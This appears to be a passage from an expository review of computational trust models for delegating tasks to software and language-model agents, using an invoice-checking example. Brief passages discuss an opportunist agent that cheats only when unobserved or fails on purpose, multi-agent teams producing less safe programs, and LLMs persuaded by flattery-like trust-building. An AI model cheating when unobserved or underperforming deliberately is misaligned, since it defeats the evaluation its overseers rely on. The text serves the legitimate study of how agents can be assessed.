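The ranking reversed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. A trustor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves when working alone, or even from how the same team did on another task.

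The coders in these teams could not message one another. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers added a group chat for all nine agents. On the sepsis task, the chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but it did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close it either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system.

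Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with the authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The combination brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but an 8-point gap remained on the recommender with Opus 4.6.

All five models are Anthropic's. The single agent's choice is also only one possible standard. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score at four times the permitted cost. A trustor who cared more about money might prefer some of the teams' programs, but would hardly want to end up with them through a failure to test the result.

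Each coder may well have been competent, willing and persistent about its own module, but the manager had delegated individual modules, and no coder had clearly taken on the goal of a safe program. The same could happen if Y divided X's invoices among eight helpers, giving each a group of suppliers. A supplier that trades under two names could bill the same delivery twice, and two helpers could each approve an invoice that looked correct on its own. Even if the helpers talked at length, they might not find the duplicate unless one of them had the job of comparing the batches and the right to overrule the others.

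## Estimating the parts from evidence

X has to decide whether to give Y the invoices. It can see Y's price, a certificate, a list of past jobs and how Y answers messages, but it can't see Y's competence, willingness, persistence or motivation. The economist Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta called such hidden qualities *krypta* and the visible signs of them *manifesta*.

Chandrasekharan (2002) explains why this leaves the trustor, X, with two problems. X must look for signs that Y has the qualities that would make Y trustworthy. But agents without those qualities also have a reason to display the signs, so X must then ask whether the signs are reliable.

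*From Manifesta to Krypta*, by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, lists several sources of evidence that X can use: direct experience, reports from others (including general reputation), and reasoning from other things X knows, such as the trustee's category. Direct experience requires repeated dealings with the same agent, and reports require a network of reporters, some of whom may be biased. When a stranger has just joined the network, X may have only the category to go on.

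### Judging a stranger by category

Falcone and colleagues tested whether software agents could benefit from judging strangers by category, as people do when they trust a bus driver they have never met. Their simulation had 100 trustees from the medical world. Each had a profession, such as dentist or surgeon, and a disposition, such as careful or impulsive. These categories set ranges for the trustee's hidden features. For example, a careful agent had an attention score between 90 and 100 but an availability score of only 40 to 60.

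Each task had minimum requirements. A dental operation called for a specialist in dentistry with an expertise of 80 and an attention of 90. The trustors could see a trustee's categories but not its exact scores. In each of 200 rounds, a trustor delegated the task to one trustee, and its score was the result as a share of what the best available trustee would have achieved. Falcone and colleagues compared six strategies, first with no influence from outside conditions and then with conditions that could shift a result by up to 20% either way. The average scores for the dental operation were:

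| What the trustor used | No outside influence | Up to 20% either way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Experience | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Categories | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Categories and experience | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Categories and outside conditions | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The trustor that used only experience spent about 100 rounds trying every trustee once, so it sent dental patients to surgeons and cancer specialists. A trustor that also used categories found the best dentist in about 25 rounds.

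The size of this advantage depends on the length of the run. The score of 0.76 matches 100 rounds of guessing, at an average of 0.52, followed by 100 perfect rounds. If the experience-only trustor kept choosing perfectly, its average would overtake the categories-only trustor's after about 335 rounds, because the categories-only trustor never learns which dentist is best. Falcone and colleagues also call their experience-only strategy naive, and a smarter one might settle for a good dentist without trying all 100 agents.

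When outside conditions mattered a lot, the same dentist did well in one round and badly in the next, so knowing the conditions helped more than knowing the dentist's record. When conditions had an influence of only 5%, the trustor that used all the evidence scored 0.93, lower than the 0.97 scored by the one that ignored conditions. Falcone and colleagues suggest that the first trustor gave the conditions too much weight.

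### When categories mislead

The signs in these simulations are always accurate, so every agent that looks like a dentist is one. Categories can still fail when they don't match what the task needs. Falcone and colleagues included an infection that called for no particular specialism. For this task, the trustor with both categories and experience needed about 75 rounds to search the professions one by one, and its average of 0.92 was no better than that of the trustor using categories alone. Similarly, knowing that Y is an accounting agent may not help X much if the job is to spot forged letterheads.

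A trustor that considers only the "right" category will also never discover an exceptional agent outside it.

X may be wrong about what a category implies. In *Facing Openness with Socio Cognitive Trust and Categories*, Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues replaced five of the 100 trustees every round, so experience with individuals soon went out of date. Their trustors had to find agents to treat chickenpox and learn how much weight each category deserved. A trustor that started with sensible weights, including 0.83 for paediatricians, learned to predict results accurately within six rounds. One that started with misleading weights, including 0.17 for paediatricians, took about 50 rounds, and one that started with equal weights took 16.

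The misled trustor recovered because it kept trying different agents. If it had refused to deal with paediatricians, it would never have seen the results that corrected its mistaken belief. Marsh described the same trap for distrust in general.

Chandrasekharan treats stereotypes and prejudice as part of the trust problem, since people infer trustworthiness from skin colour, gender and height. Venanzi and colleagues made being female a formal requirement of the chickenpox task, so preferring women was correct in that task. Yet after training, the trustors gave women a weight of about 0.52 and men about 0.48. A trustor that found such a small difference among real agents would have trouble telling whether the category was relevant or the difference was due to chance in its own experience.

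For language-model agents, the most obvious category is the underlying model. Knowing the model probably helps X estimate competence more than willingness, because two owners can give the same model very different instructions.

### Why competence shows sooner than motivation

Suppose X slips ten faulty invoices into a trial batch. A good checker catches each with a probability of 95% and a poor one with a probability of 50%, independently. If Y catches all ten, the odds that Y is a good checker rise by a factor of

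$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 613$$

Now suppose X wants to know whether Y is honest or an opportunist. The opportunist works properly except when a tempting chance to cheat comes up, about one night in 100. After 100 clean nights, the odds that Y is honest have risen by a factor of only

$$\frac{1}{0.99^{100}} \approx 2.7$$

Even this assumes that X would notice the cheating. If the opportunist cheats only when X can't notice, the factor is 1, so X learns nothing from any number of clean nights.

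Every invoice tests Y's competence, but few test its motives. Success is also hard to fake, because an agent can't find errors without the skill to do so, unless someone has leaked the answers. But an agent can easily fail on purpose, so X can't tell from a poor result whether Y was unable or unwilling to find the errors. An opportunist can also easily behave as if it had good motives, and it gains from doing so.

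Willingness and persistence are harder to estimate than competence but easier than motivation. X can see each morning whether Y started the job and whether Y finished it, but the pattern may not last if Y's reasons change.

### Reading a human teammate

Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, tried to work out which signs indicate which hidden qualities. In their setting, an artificial agent is the trustor and a human teammate is the trustee. The agent needs separate beliefs about the person's competence and willingness. Using the ability-benevolence-integrity model, they derive competence from ability, and willingness from benevolence and integrity.

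| Hidden quality | Signs the agent could observe |
|---|---|
| Ability | Scores, time taken, appropriate use of tools |
| Benevolence | Agreeing to requests that don't serve the person's own goal; helping one agent more than others |
| Integrity | How often the person gives up a task, says one thing and does another, or treats one agent less fairly than the rest |

Benevolence is hard to observe at a first meeting because it develops within a relationship. Favouritism is also hard to see early on, because the agent has to watch how the person treats several teammates. The number of abandoned tasks seems to reflect persistence more than integrity, though the same count could have several causes.

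In a preliminary study, two artificial agents asked people for help with simple tasks. The participants seemed to weigh the points they could earn against the effort, choose whatever looked advantageous at the start, and stick with it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore added the person's *strategy*, meaning the costs and benefits the person perceives, as another hidden factor. Someone who drops an agent's task may be unreliable in general, or may have noticed that another task earns the same points in half the time. An agent that can't distinguish these cases will misjudge the person as soon as the points change. The researchers leave open how an agent could observe perceived costs.

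### Perceived benevolence as a range

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have worked on how a software agent could store and update such judgements. Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues, in *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness*, represent a trustee's trustworthiness in the eyes of a trustor as a triple,

$$\langle \text{competence},\ \text{benevolence},\ \text{integrity} \rangle$$

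and decline to reduce it to one number, because different jobs make different parts important. For competence, Y's knowledge, skills and resources must each reach X's threshold for every step of the plan. Great skill at reading invoices can't make up for having no access to the archive.

The paper's measure of integrity compares how far Y's plan satisfies certain values with how far X's principles require it to, and integrity falls as the difference grows. Because the formula squares the differences, Y's integrity score falls as much for guarding suppliers' data more strictly than X requires as for guarding it less strictly. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of a principle as a *minimum* acceptable level.

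In Lalieu, Zurek and van Engers (2025), in *Model of the Influence of External Signals*, benevolence is the amount of its own values that a trustee will give up to take on the trustor's plan. X can't see this limit, but it can see which requests Y accepts and refuses. For one value, such as income, let $s$ be the sacrifice that a request involves:

$$s = \text{satisfaction under Y's original plan} - \text{satisfaction under the new plan}$$

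X keeps a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on Y's benevolence and updates them as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Y accepts:}\quad & L \leftarrow \max(L, s) \\
\text{Y refuses:}\quad & U \leftarrow \min(U, s)
\end{aligned}$$

X estimates Y's benevolence as the midpoint, $(L+U)/2$. Suppose Y's own plan for tonight would satisfy its interest in income to a degree of 0.9, and X's job only to 0.6. Y accepts the job, a sacrifice of 0.3, so $L$ becomes 0.3. Next week Y refuses a job requiring a sacrifice of 0.7, so $U$ becomes 0.7. X now estimates Y's benevolence at 0.5 and expects Y to accept a sacrifice of 0.4 but not one of 0.6.

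Lalieu and colleagues assume that failures come from a lack of benevolence, and that X knows which values decided a refusal. They acknowledge that a trustor often won't know this. If Y refused because it had no tool for reading scans, X would lower the upper bound without good reason. Acceptance is ambiguous too, since Y may give up income tonight in the hope of earning more next month.

The bounds can also cross. If Y has accepted a sacrifice of 0.3 and later refuses one of 0.2, $U$ drops below $L$, and no fixed level of benevolence fits both choices. This could easily happen with a real agent whose goodwill changes, but Lalieu and colleagues leave inconsistent behaviour aside. Both Amsterdam groups illustrate their models with small BDI programs, which show that an agent can calculate the estimates. Comparing those estimates with how independent trustees behave would be a much harder test.

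### Signs that are cheap to fake

In an example that Chandrasekharan takes from Bacharach and Gambetta, a wicked uncle smiles to seem kind. He can do this as easily as an uncle who smiles because he is kind, so the smile doesn't help a child to tell them apart. Y's assurance that it takes confidentiality very seriously is weak evidence for the same reason, since Y could give it just as easily without meaning it.

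A sign is informative when agents with the hidden quality find it worth the cost and agents without it don't. A dealer who knows that his used cars are bad can't afford to offer a three-year guarantee. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give a condition for separating trustees who want a lasting relationship from those who would cheat at once:

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} - P > c > T - P$$

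Here $R$ is the trustee's profit from one honest job, $\delta$ is the chance of another job after each one, $T$ is the profit from cheating once, $P$ is what the trustee gets if nobody hires it, and $c$ is the cost of the sign.

Suppose an honest agent earns 10 a night from X with a 90% chance of further work each time, or 100 in total on average. A cheat makes 40 on its first night and then loses X's business. An agent that X doesn't hire gets nothing. Any sign that costs the applicant between 40 and 100 will separate the two. If X insists on an audit that costs the applicant 60, the honest agent still makes 40, while the cheat would lose 20 and so stays away. If Y agrees to the audit, X learns that Y expects to be around for a long time. This is evidence of the self-interested motive that Hardin described, but not of goodwill.

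Expensive signs aren't always worth demanding. Say X also gains 10 from each honest night and loses 50 to a cheat. If a share $p$ of agents are honest, hiring one at random is worthwhile when

$$100p - 50(1-p) > 0$$

which is true whenever more than a third are honest. Above that level, X can do well without any sign, and the honest agents save the cost of the audit.

Przepiorka and Diekmann tested their theory in laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Some trustees could expect repeated dealings and others could not, and in some games they could spend money on a signal. Most of the predictions held in all three countries, but the main one, that the chance to signal would raise the overall level of trust, did not. Under certain conditions, the chance to signal lowered trust. Przepiorka and Diekmann attribute this to the many short-term trustees who honoured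 trust anyway, for unselfish reasons. A signal meant to expose them as untrustworthy was therefore misleading.

A sign can be reliable even if honest agents can produce it easily. Chandrasekharan describes a species of sparrow in which a black bib advertises aggressiveness. A weak bird could easily grow one, but other birds punish the fraud by picking fights with it. Institutions can also back a sign, as a government does with police uniforms.

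Software offers one unusually good sign, *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The recipient can check the proof easily without trusting whoever wrote it. Chandrasekharan pointed out in 2002 that these proofs covered only safety, such as limits on the data a program may read, and that none existed to show that an agent would do a job delegated to it. X could use such a proof to establish that Y's code can't open the payroll files, but would need other evidence to judge whether Y will read the invoices carefully.

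### Language models as judges of trustworthiness

If X is a language-model agent, it may form its view of Y by reading Y's messages. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify willingness and competence in a conversation. They gave four now-superseded models a definition of trust drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone, along with invented dialogues between a professor and Alex, who hopes to do a PhD with him.

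For two of the dialogues, they scored the models' answers from 0 (entirely wrong) to 3 (a complete match with the first author's reading). GPT-4o did best overall. On the first dialogue, it scored 2 for willingness and 3 for everything else. Gemma 2 scored only 1 for willingness on both dialogues, and Llama 3.3 scored 1 for both willingness and competence on the second, in which Alex has missed a deadline again. GPT-4o credited the professor with advice he had never given.

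These scores measure agreement with one reader, who was also one of the researchers. Alex is fictional, so there was no correct answer about how willing he was. A better test would use conversations between real agents and compare the models' judgements with what the agents did next. This comparison matters because agents don't always do what they say they will. After missing the deadline, for example, Alex promises to do everything he can to turn things around, but in the next dialogue he leaves for a job in industry.

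Debnath and colleagues also asked the models to play a professor or a student and win the other's trust. The models suggested sensible plans, such as replying warmly, stressing shared interests and keeping in regular contact. Both honest and dishonest agents could use these plans. Writing a warm, attentive message used to take a person some effort, but a language model can write thousands for very little money, so X should treat such messages as weaker evidence of trustworthiness.

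The models that receive such messages may not discount them. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3). They tried to build one copy's trust in the other through a short friendly conversation, a friendly conversation written in advance, or instructions telling it that the two had a history together. None of this was good evidence that the other copy was competent or honest.

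They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-question questionnaire that psychologists use for couples, which covers how dependable and predictable a partner is and how much faith the trustor has in that partner. The second was a set of 36 investment games, with budgets from $10 to $100,000, in which the trustor decided how much money to entrust to the trustee. In the third, the trustee argued against the trustor's answer to a disputed question, and the researchers recorded whether the trustor changed it.

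All the methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. GPT-4o also expressed much more trust in its partner after a friendly conversation. But when the stakes were high, DeepSeek-V3 tended to invest less after the trust-building. Across the different versions of each method, the three kinds of measure were either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated. For example, combining a friendly conversation with instructions to the trustor ranked first for its effect on persuasion and last for its effect on investment.

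Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking a model how much it trusts another can be misleading, and they suspect that the high questionnaire scores come partly from a tendency to please. Newer models may be harder to sway, but X's owner still shouldn't rely on X's own claim to be suitably cautious about Y. A better test would be to have a friendly stranger ask X to change a supplier's bank details and see whether X does it. X could also score Y's trial batch before reading any of Y's messages, so that Y's charm can't affect the scores.

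## From the parts to a decision to delegate

X has tested Y and Z and estimated each part of their trustworthiness. It still has to use these estimates to decide what to do with the 500 invoices. The usual method is to combine the estimates into one number and compare it with a threshold. Researchers disagree about how to combine the estimates and where the threshold comes from.

### The degree of trust

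Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply. For a task $\tau$, made up of an action $\alpha$ and a goal $g$, X's *degree of trust* in Y is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{DoT}_{XY\tau} =\;& \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Opp}_Y(\alpha,g)] \times \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Ability}_Y(\alpha)] \\
&\times \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Intend}_Y(\alpha,g)] \times \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Persist}_Y(\alpha,g)]
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathrm{DoC}_X$ is a number between 0 and 1, the "degree of credibility" that X gives to the belief in brackets. The four beliefs are that Y will have the opportunity to reach the goal by acting, that Y is able to act, that Y intends to, and that Y will persist. If any factor is close to zero, so is the result. This seems right, since Y's skill is no use to X if Y does not intend to do the job.

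Motivation affects the result only through X's figures for intention and persistence, because it is not itself a factor in the formula. If X announces that it is closing down, Y loses its interest in future business and X should lower both figures, but the formula doesn't specify this adjustment or its size. A motive that affects neither figure doesn't change the result, so a Y that finishes the invoices but also sells the suppliers' bank details gets the same degree of trust as an honest one.

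Suppose X's figures are these:

| | Opportunity | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

Y is skilled but may leave the job unfinished, so X could ask it to report after every 50 invoices and remind it of the job if a report is late. If these checkpoints raise Y's persistence to 0.9, the degree of trust in Y rises to 0.69. Z will work all night but make mistakes. Even perfect persistence would raise trust in Z only to 0.49, so Z needs help with the work, such as a tool that converts foreign currencies. If that help raises Z's ability to 0.9, trust in Z also reaches 0.69.

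The meaning of the inputs is less clear. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a degree of credibility expresses both the probability of the fact and the trustor's trust in its own belief, but these can differ. X might put Y's intention at 0.6 because Y has accepted 60% of such jobs over several years, or because X has heard one encouraging rumour and doesn't know what to make of it. Another hour of enquiries could easily change the second estimate but not the first. Castelfranchi and Falcone also give full weight to "faith", their word for confidence without evidence. They regard trust with too much faith in it as irrational, but a 0.9 based on faith and a 0.9 based on evidence give the same product in their formula.

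### When the parts depend on each other

Multiplying the factors is correct only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone state as an assumption. This assumption often fails. Suppose Y can do 60 of every 100 jobs X might offer, and takes on exactly those 60. Its ability and intention are both 0.6, so their product is 0.36. But Y is both able and willing to do 60 of the 100 jobs, so the correct figure is 0.6.

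The estimate can also be too high. Other clients may compete for Y on the jobs it does best, leaving Y free for X mostly when the work doesn't suit it. If Y is able to do 60 of 100 jobs and willing to do 60, it must be both able and willing on at least 20, so the correct figure could be as low as 0.2.

For four parts with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_4$, the chance that all of them hold must satisfy

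$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i - 3\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all four}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

This gives a range from 0.35 to 0.6 for both Y and Z. The 0.46 in the table is one point in that range, and X has no particular reason to choose it unless X believes the parts are unrelated.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's own theory suggests that they are related. An agent has to believe that it can do a task before it will intend to, and a skilled agent finds ways around obstacles, which improves its opportunities. A trustor can allow for this by estimating each part on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

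$$P(O)\times P(A \mid O)\times P(I \mid O,A)\times P(S \mid O,A,I)$$

Here $O$ is opportunity, $A$ ability, $I$ intention and $S$ persistence, and the bar means "given". This product is correct whether or not the parts are independent. Persistence is already conditional on intention, because an agent can't persist in an intention it never had. The other figures need more care. In the example of the 60 jobs, X should ask how often Y takes on a job *that it can do*. Y always does, so the product is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. But X needs more records for this method, because each figure is based on a smaller set of past jobs than the one before.

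Another way to avoid multiplying is to take the smallest figure. Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, use a logic of graded beliefs in which an agent holds a combined belief at least as strongly as the weakest belief in it. Their program treats that minimum as the strength of trust. The minimum gives the right answer, 0.6, for the agent that only takes jobs it can do. But it also gives 0.6 for an agent that scores 0.6 on all four parts, whose chance of success would be only 0.13 if the parts were independent. The minimum, read as a probability, is the top of the range above, so it suits a trustor that can tolerate being wrong.

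### Alternatives, thresholds and acceptable damage

Whether 0.46 is enough depends on what else X could do. Let success be worth $G$ to X and failure cost it $L$, and let $A$ now be the value of X's best alternative. If $p$ is the degree of trust, and X can treat it as a probability, X should delegate when

$$pG - (1-p)L > A \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > \frac{A+L}{G+L}$$

The right-hand side is a threshold for trust. Suppose a success is worth 100 and a failure loses 50, as before, and X could check the largest invoices itself, which would be worth $A = 25$. The threshold is then $75/150 = 0.5$, so X should not delegate the job to either agent as things stand. Paying 5 for Y's checkpoints raises the threshold to 0.53, but it also raises the degree of trust in Y to 0.69, so X should delegate to Y. If X had no time to check anything, $A$ would be zero and the threshold would be only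 0.33, so X could delegate to either agent without adding any help.

X can also use the comparison to decide when to stop looking for evidence. Castelfranchi and Falcone say X should stop when the next piece of evidence seems worth less than it costs to get. If X already trusts Y to a degree of 0.8 and no affordable test could bring that below 0.7, testing Y further is a waste of money. They describe this as a kind of excess trust, unrelated to overconfidence, in which the trustor knows more good things about the trustee than it needs to.

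They make the decision depend on the trustor's readiness to accept risk as well as on expected value, so two trustors with the same figures may decide differently. They also suggest a limit on *acceptable damage*. If the possible loss exceeds this limit, the trustor refuses, however unlikely the loss and however large the gain.

Suppose X could let Y pay the invoices as well as check them. This would save X 200, but there is a 1% chance that Y sends out money wrongly and costs X 10,000. The expected value is

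$$0.99 \times 200 - 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 98$$

which looks like a good deal. A damage limit of 1,000 would rule it out. A decision theorist could object that if losing 10,000 would ruin X, then X has simply put too low a cost on the loss, and with the right cost no separate limit would be necessary. That is true in principle, but X would also need to know the probability very accurately. If the chance of a bad payment is 3% instead of 1%, the expected value falls to −106. X is unlikely to be able to tell 1% from 3% on the evidence of a few dozen nights, whereas it can work out quite easily how much is in the account.

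The limit is still crude, because it rules out a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,001 but allows a hundred separate jobs that each put 900 at risk. X would also have to limit the total at risk.

### Marsh's two formulas

Marsh had built a threshold into his formalism six years earlier. His agents compare how much trust they have with how much they need, as he describes it in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of a later textbook.

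The first is *situational trust*, the trust that $x$ has in $y$ in situation $\alpha$:

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = \widehat{T_x(y)} \times I_x(\alpha) \times U_x(\alpha)$$

$U_x(\alpha)$ is the utility of the situation to $x$, and $I_x(\alpha)$ is its importance to $x$. $\widehat{T_x(y)}$ is $x$'s estimate of its general trust in $y$, based on past dealings. Trust ranges from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1 (blind trust). Marsh excludes +1 because someone who trusts blindly no longer considers the other agent at all, and he doesn't count that as trust.

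The second quantity is the *cooperation threshold*:

$$\mathrm{CT}_x(\alpha) = \frac{\mathrm{Risk}_x(\alpha)}{\mathrm{Competence}_x(y,\alpha) + \widehat{T_x(y)}} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

Agent $x$ cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. X's situational trust in Y is 0.50 with a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.9 and general trust of 0.7. If X puts the risk at 0.3 and Y's competence at 0.8, the threshold is 0.18, so X hands over the invoices.

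Unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone, Marsh includes the value of the outcome in trust itself. X therefore trusts Y less with a job that matters less, even if X is just as sure that Y will do it. Marsh's formalism also has no separate terms for intention and persistence, so any doubt that Y will see the job through is folded into the overall trust value. An agent's temperament changes its estimate of Y. If Y earned trust values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three similar jobs, an optimist uses the highest value, a pessimist uses the lowest, and a realist uses the average, 0.6. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, a cautious trustor can instead hold the same beliefs as a bold one but demand more before delegating.

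Marsh listed several odd results. Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so an agent that completely distrusts another, in a situation that can only harm it, has a situational trust close to +1. He calls this behaviour Machiavellian. The threshold formula gives worse results. If X distrusts Y at −0.9 and rates its competence at 0.4, the denominator is −0.5. With a risk of 0.5 and an importance of 1, the threshold is −1, so X will cooperate with an agent it strongly distrusts. If Y's competence then improves to 1, the denominator becomes 0.1, the threshold rises to 5, and X refuses. Marsh called such behaviour "clearly nonsensical" and thought he might have to take trust out of the denominator. *And so, to Calculations* removes it, and also sets any threshold below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

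Importance causes a subtler problem. Marsh wanted an agent to need more trust for an important job, so he multiplied the threshold by importance. But he also multiplied situational trust by importance. As long as importance is above zero, it cancels, and the test (for positive denominators) comes down to

$$U_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T_x(y)} \times \big(\mathrm{Competence}_x(y,\alpha) + \widehat{T_x(y)}\big) > \mathrm{Risk}_x(\alpha)$$

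Importance then has no effect on the decision, except where it has already influenced another estimate, as it does in Marsh's formula for the competence of a complete stranger. With the textbook's simpler threshold, and leaving aside values that it cuts off at 0 or 1, the same step gives

$$U_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T_x(y)} \times \mathrm{Competence}_x(y,\alpha) > \mathrm{Risk}_x(\alpha)$$

This approach is close to Castelfranchi and Falcone's. The trustor multiplies a general estimate of the trustee by the trustee's competence and compares the result with the risk.

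Marsh also considered the opposite attitude to importance, that an urgent job calls for a *lower* threshold because somebody has to do it. To model this, he divided by importance instead of multiplying by it. He noticed that this makes the threshold higher, not lower, when importance is less than 1, which is its maximum value.

### Fuzzy cognitive maps

Both approaches so far give each part a fixed role. Castelfranchi and Falcone's group also implemented their theory as a *fuzzy cognitive map*, in which the influence of each part can change with the situation and with the trustor's personality. The map is a network. Each node holds a value, for example for ability, and each arrow has a weight that says how strongly one node raises or lowers another. A program recalculates every node from those that point to it,

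$$a_j \leftarrow f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the value of node $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$, and $f$ keeps the result within a fixed range. The program repeats this until the values settle.

In a very small map, the four parts point directly to trust and their weights add up to 1, so $f$ is not needed. Suppose that overnight, when nobody is watching, X gives persistence a weight of 0.4 and each of the other parts 0.2. During the day X can notice when an agent stops, so it gives ability 0.4 and each of the other parts, including persistence, 0.2.

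| | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight (persistence counts double) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| By day (ability counts double) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The map distinguishes two agents that the product rated as equal, and it ranks a different one first for each shift. But a weighted sum lets high scores offset a zero on something essential. An agent with perfect scores for everything except intention, where it scores zero, would get 0.8 even though it would not check any invoices. A designer can add arrows to prevent this, but has to justify the weight of each one.

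X could also get much of the benefit without weights. If X will remind Y of the job during the day, Y is more likely to finish it then, so X can raise Y's figure for persistence for the day shift. The product then favours Y for that shift.

### A probabilistic logic of trust

A more thorough solution to the independence problem is to build a model of the whole situation and compute the chance of success from it. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) describes a logic for doing this. The model is a game in which several agents act, chance affects what happens next, and each agent has goals and intentions that can change as it learns about the others.

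The logic has one operator for trust in competence and another for trust in disposition. Both depend on what would happen if the trustee, $B$, adopted a certain intention. $B$'s *legal* intentions are all those open to it in the current state. Its *possible* intentions are those it might really adopt. In a simplified form, $A$ trusts $B$'s competence to bring about $\psi$ to at least degree $q$ when

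$$\mathrm{E}_A\Big[\max_{x\,\in\,\text{legal}}\Pr(\psi \mid B\text{ adopts }x)\Big] \ge q$$

and trusts its disposition to at least degree $q$ when

$$\mathrm{E}_A\Big[\min_{x\,\in\,\text{possible}}\Pr(\psi \mid B\text{ adopts }x)\Big] \ge q$$

$\mathrm{E}_A$ averages over the ways things may have gone so far, weighting each by how likely $A$ thinks it is. Competence is the best $B$ could do if it chose to, and disposition is the worst $B$ might choose.

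Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two players. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the $15 into $40, then share it equally or keep it all. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an "investor" or an "opportunist". An opportunist always keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is the kind of player who usually invests. Seeing her invest makes an investor about 86% sure, so he shares.

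| Alice's view after investing | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in his competence to share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust in his disposition to share | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Alice is certain that Bob *can* share but much less certain that he will. The last two rows differ because the disposition operator uses the intentions that Bob really might adopt, while Alice's belief rests on her guess that an investor shares only three times out of four. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the objection that Alice can't normally observe Bob's intentions, and they outline a version of disposition that uses her expectations instead. The difference affects whether she should invest. She keeps $10 if she doesn't invest and gets $20 if the profit is shared, so she should invest only if the chance of a shared profit is above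 1/2. At 3/8 she should keep her money, and at 1/2 the two choices are equally good.

X should not multiply disposition by competence. Disposition is already the probability of the whole result, so it includes whatever skill the result requires, and multiplying would count that skill twice. Motivation is also relevant here, since an investor and an opportunist differ in their goals.

The worst-case rule is harsh, however, because it counts even very unlikely intentions. If Y nearly always finishes X's invoices but might, one night in a thousand, intend to leave them unfinished, X's trust in Y's disposition drops to zero. Huang and colleagues advise designers to build models in which each agent has few possible intentions at any moment.

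Huang and colleagues prove that checking whether a formula of the logic is true of a given model is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no program can decide this correctly in every case. They found restricted versions that a program can handle. The easiest can be checked in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it covers little more than whether one agent will eventually believe something, or trust another agent, with certainty. Before checking anything, X would also have to write down a model of Y's goals and intentions, which is the hardest step when Y is a language-model agent.

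### Evidence for the equations

Alistair Sutcliffe (2006), in *Trust: From Cognition to Conceptual Models and Design*, credited Castelfranchi and Falcone with a considerable synthesis of the literature. But he complained that their equations contain many assumptions with no empirical basis, and that nobody had validated the model's predictions in case studies or experiments.

His own alternative shows how hard it is to do better. It computes a trustor's *need* for trust as

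$$N_t = M + G + \mathit{env} + r\,(0.5 + p)$$

where $M$ is motivation, $G$ the importance of the goal, $\mathit{env}$ the lack of other options and $r$ the risk, each on a ten-point scale, and $p$ is the trustee's relative power on a scale from 0 to 1. In his example, $6 + 7 + 6 + 7 \times 1.3 = 28.1$. The trustor subtracts this from the trustee's reputation, on a 40-point scale, to get its initial trust. Sutcliffe says plainly that the resulting values have "no intrinsic validity" and are only good for comparing one situation with another.

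Simulations have provided some support for the theory behind the equations. Falcone, Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2005), in *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness*, compared three kinds of trustor. One chose trustees at random, and one relied only on their past performance. The third, which did best, used a model of each trustee's features, ability and motivation, and of the effect of the environment. This result is to be expected if ability, motivation and environment determine how well the simulated trustees do. The experiment is still a useful check that the extra information helps in such a world, but it can't establish that real agents work the same way.

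Hübner and colleagues applied the theory to a contest that other researchers had designed, in which programs appraise paintings. Each program knows some artistic eras better than others and has more clients than it can serve alone, so it has to buy opinions from its competitors, which may lie. Accurate appraisers attract more clients. Hübner and colleagues' program expected a competitor to answer if it had answered more than 90% of earlier requests. It expected a useful answer if the competitor seemed sincere and had a score above 0.5 for past accuracy in that era. They report that the program did quite well against the others, and that every property of the trustee in their definition proved useful.

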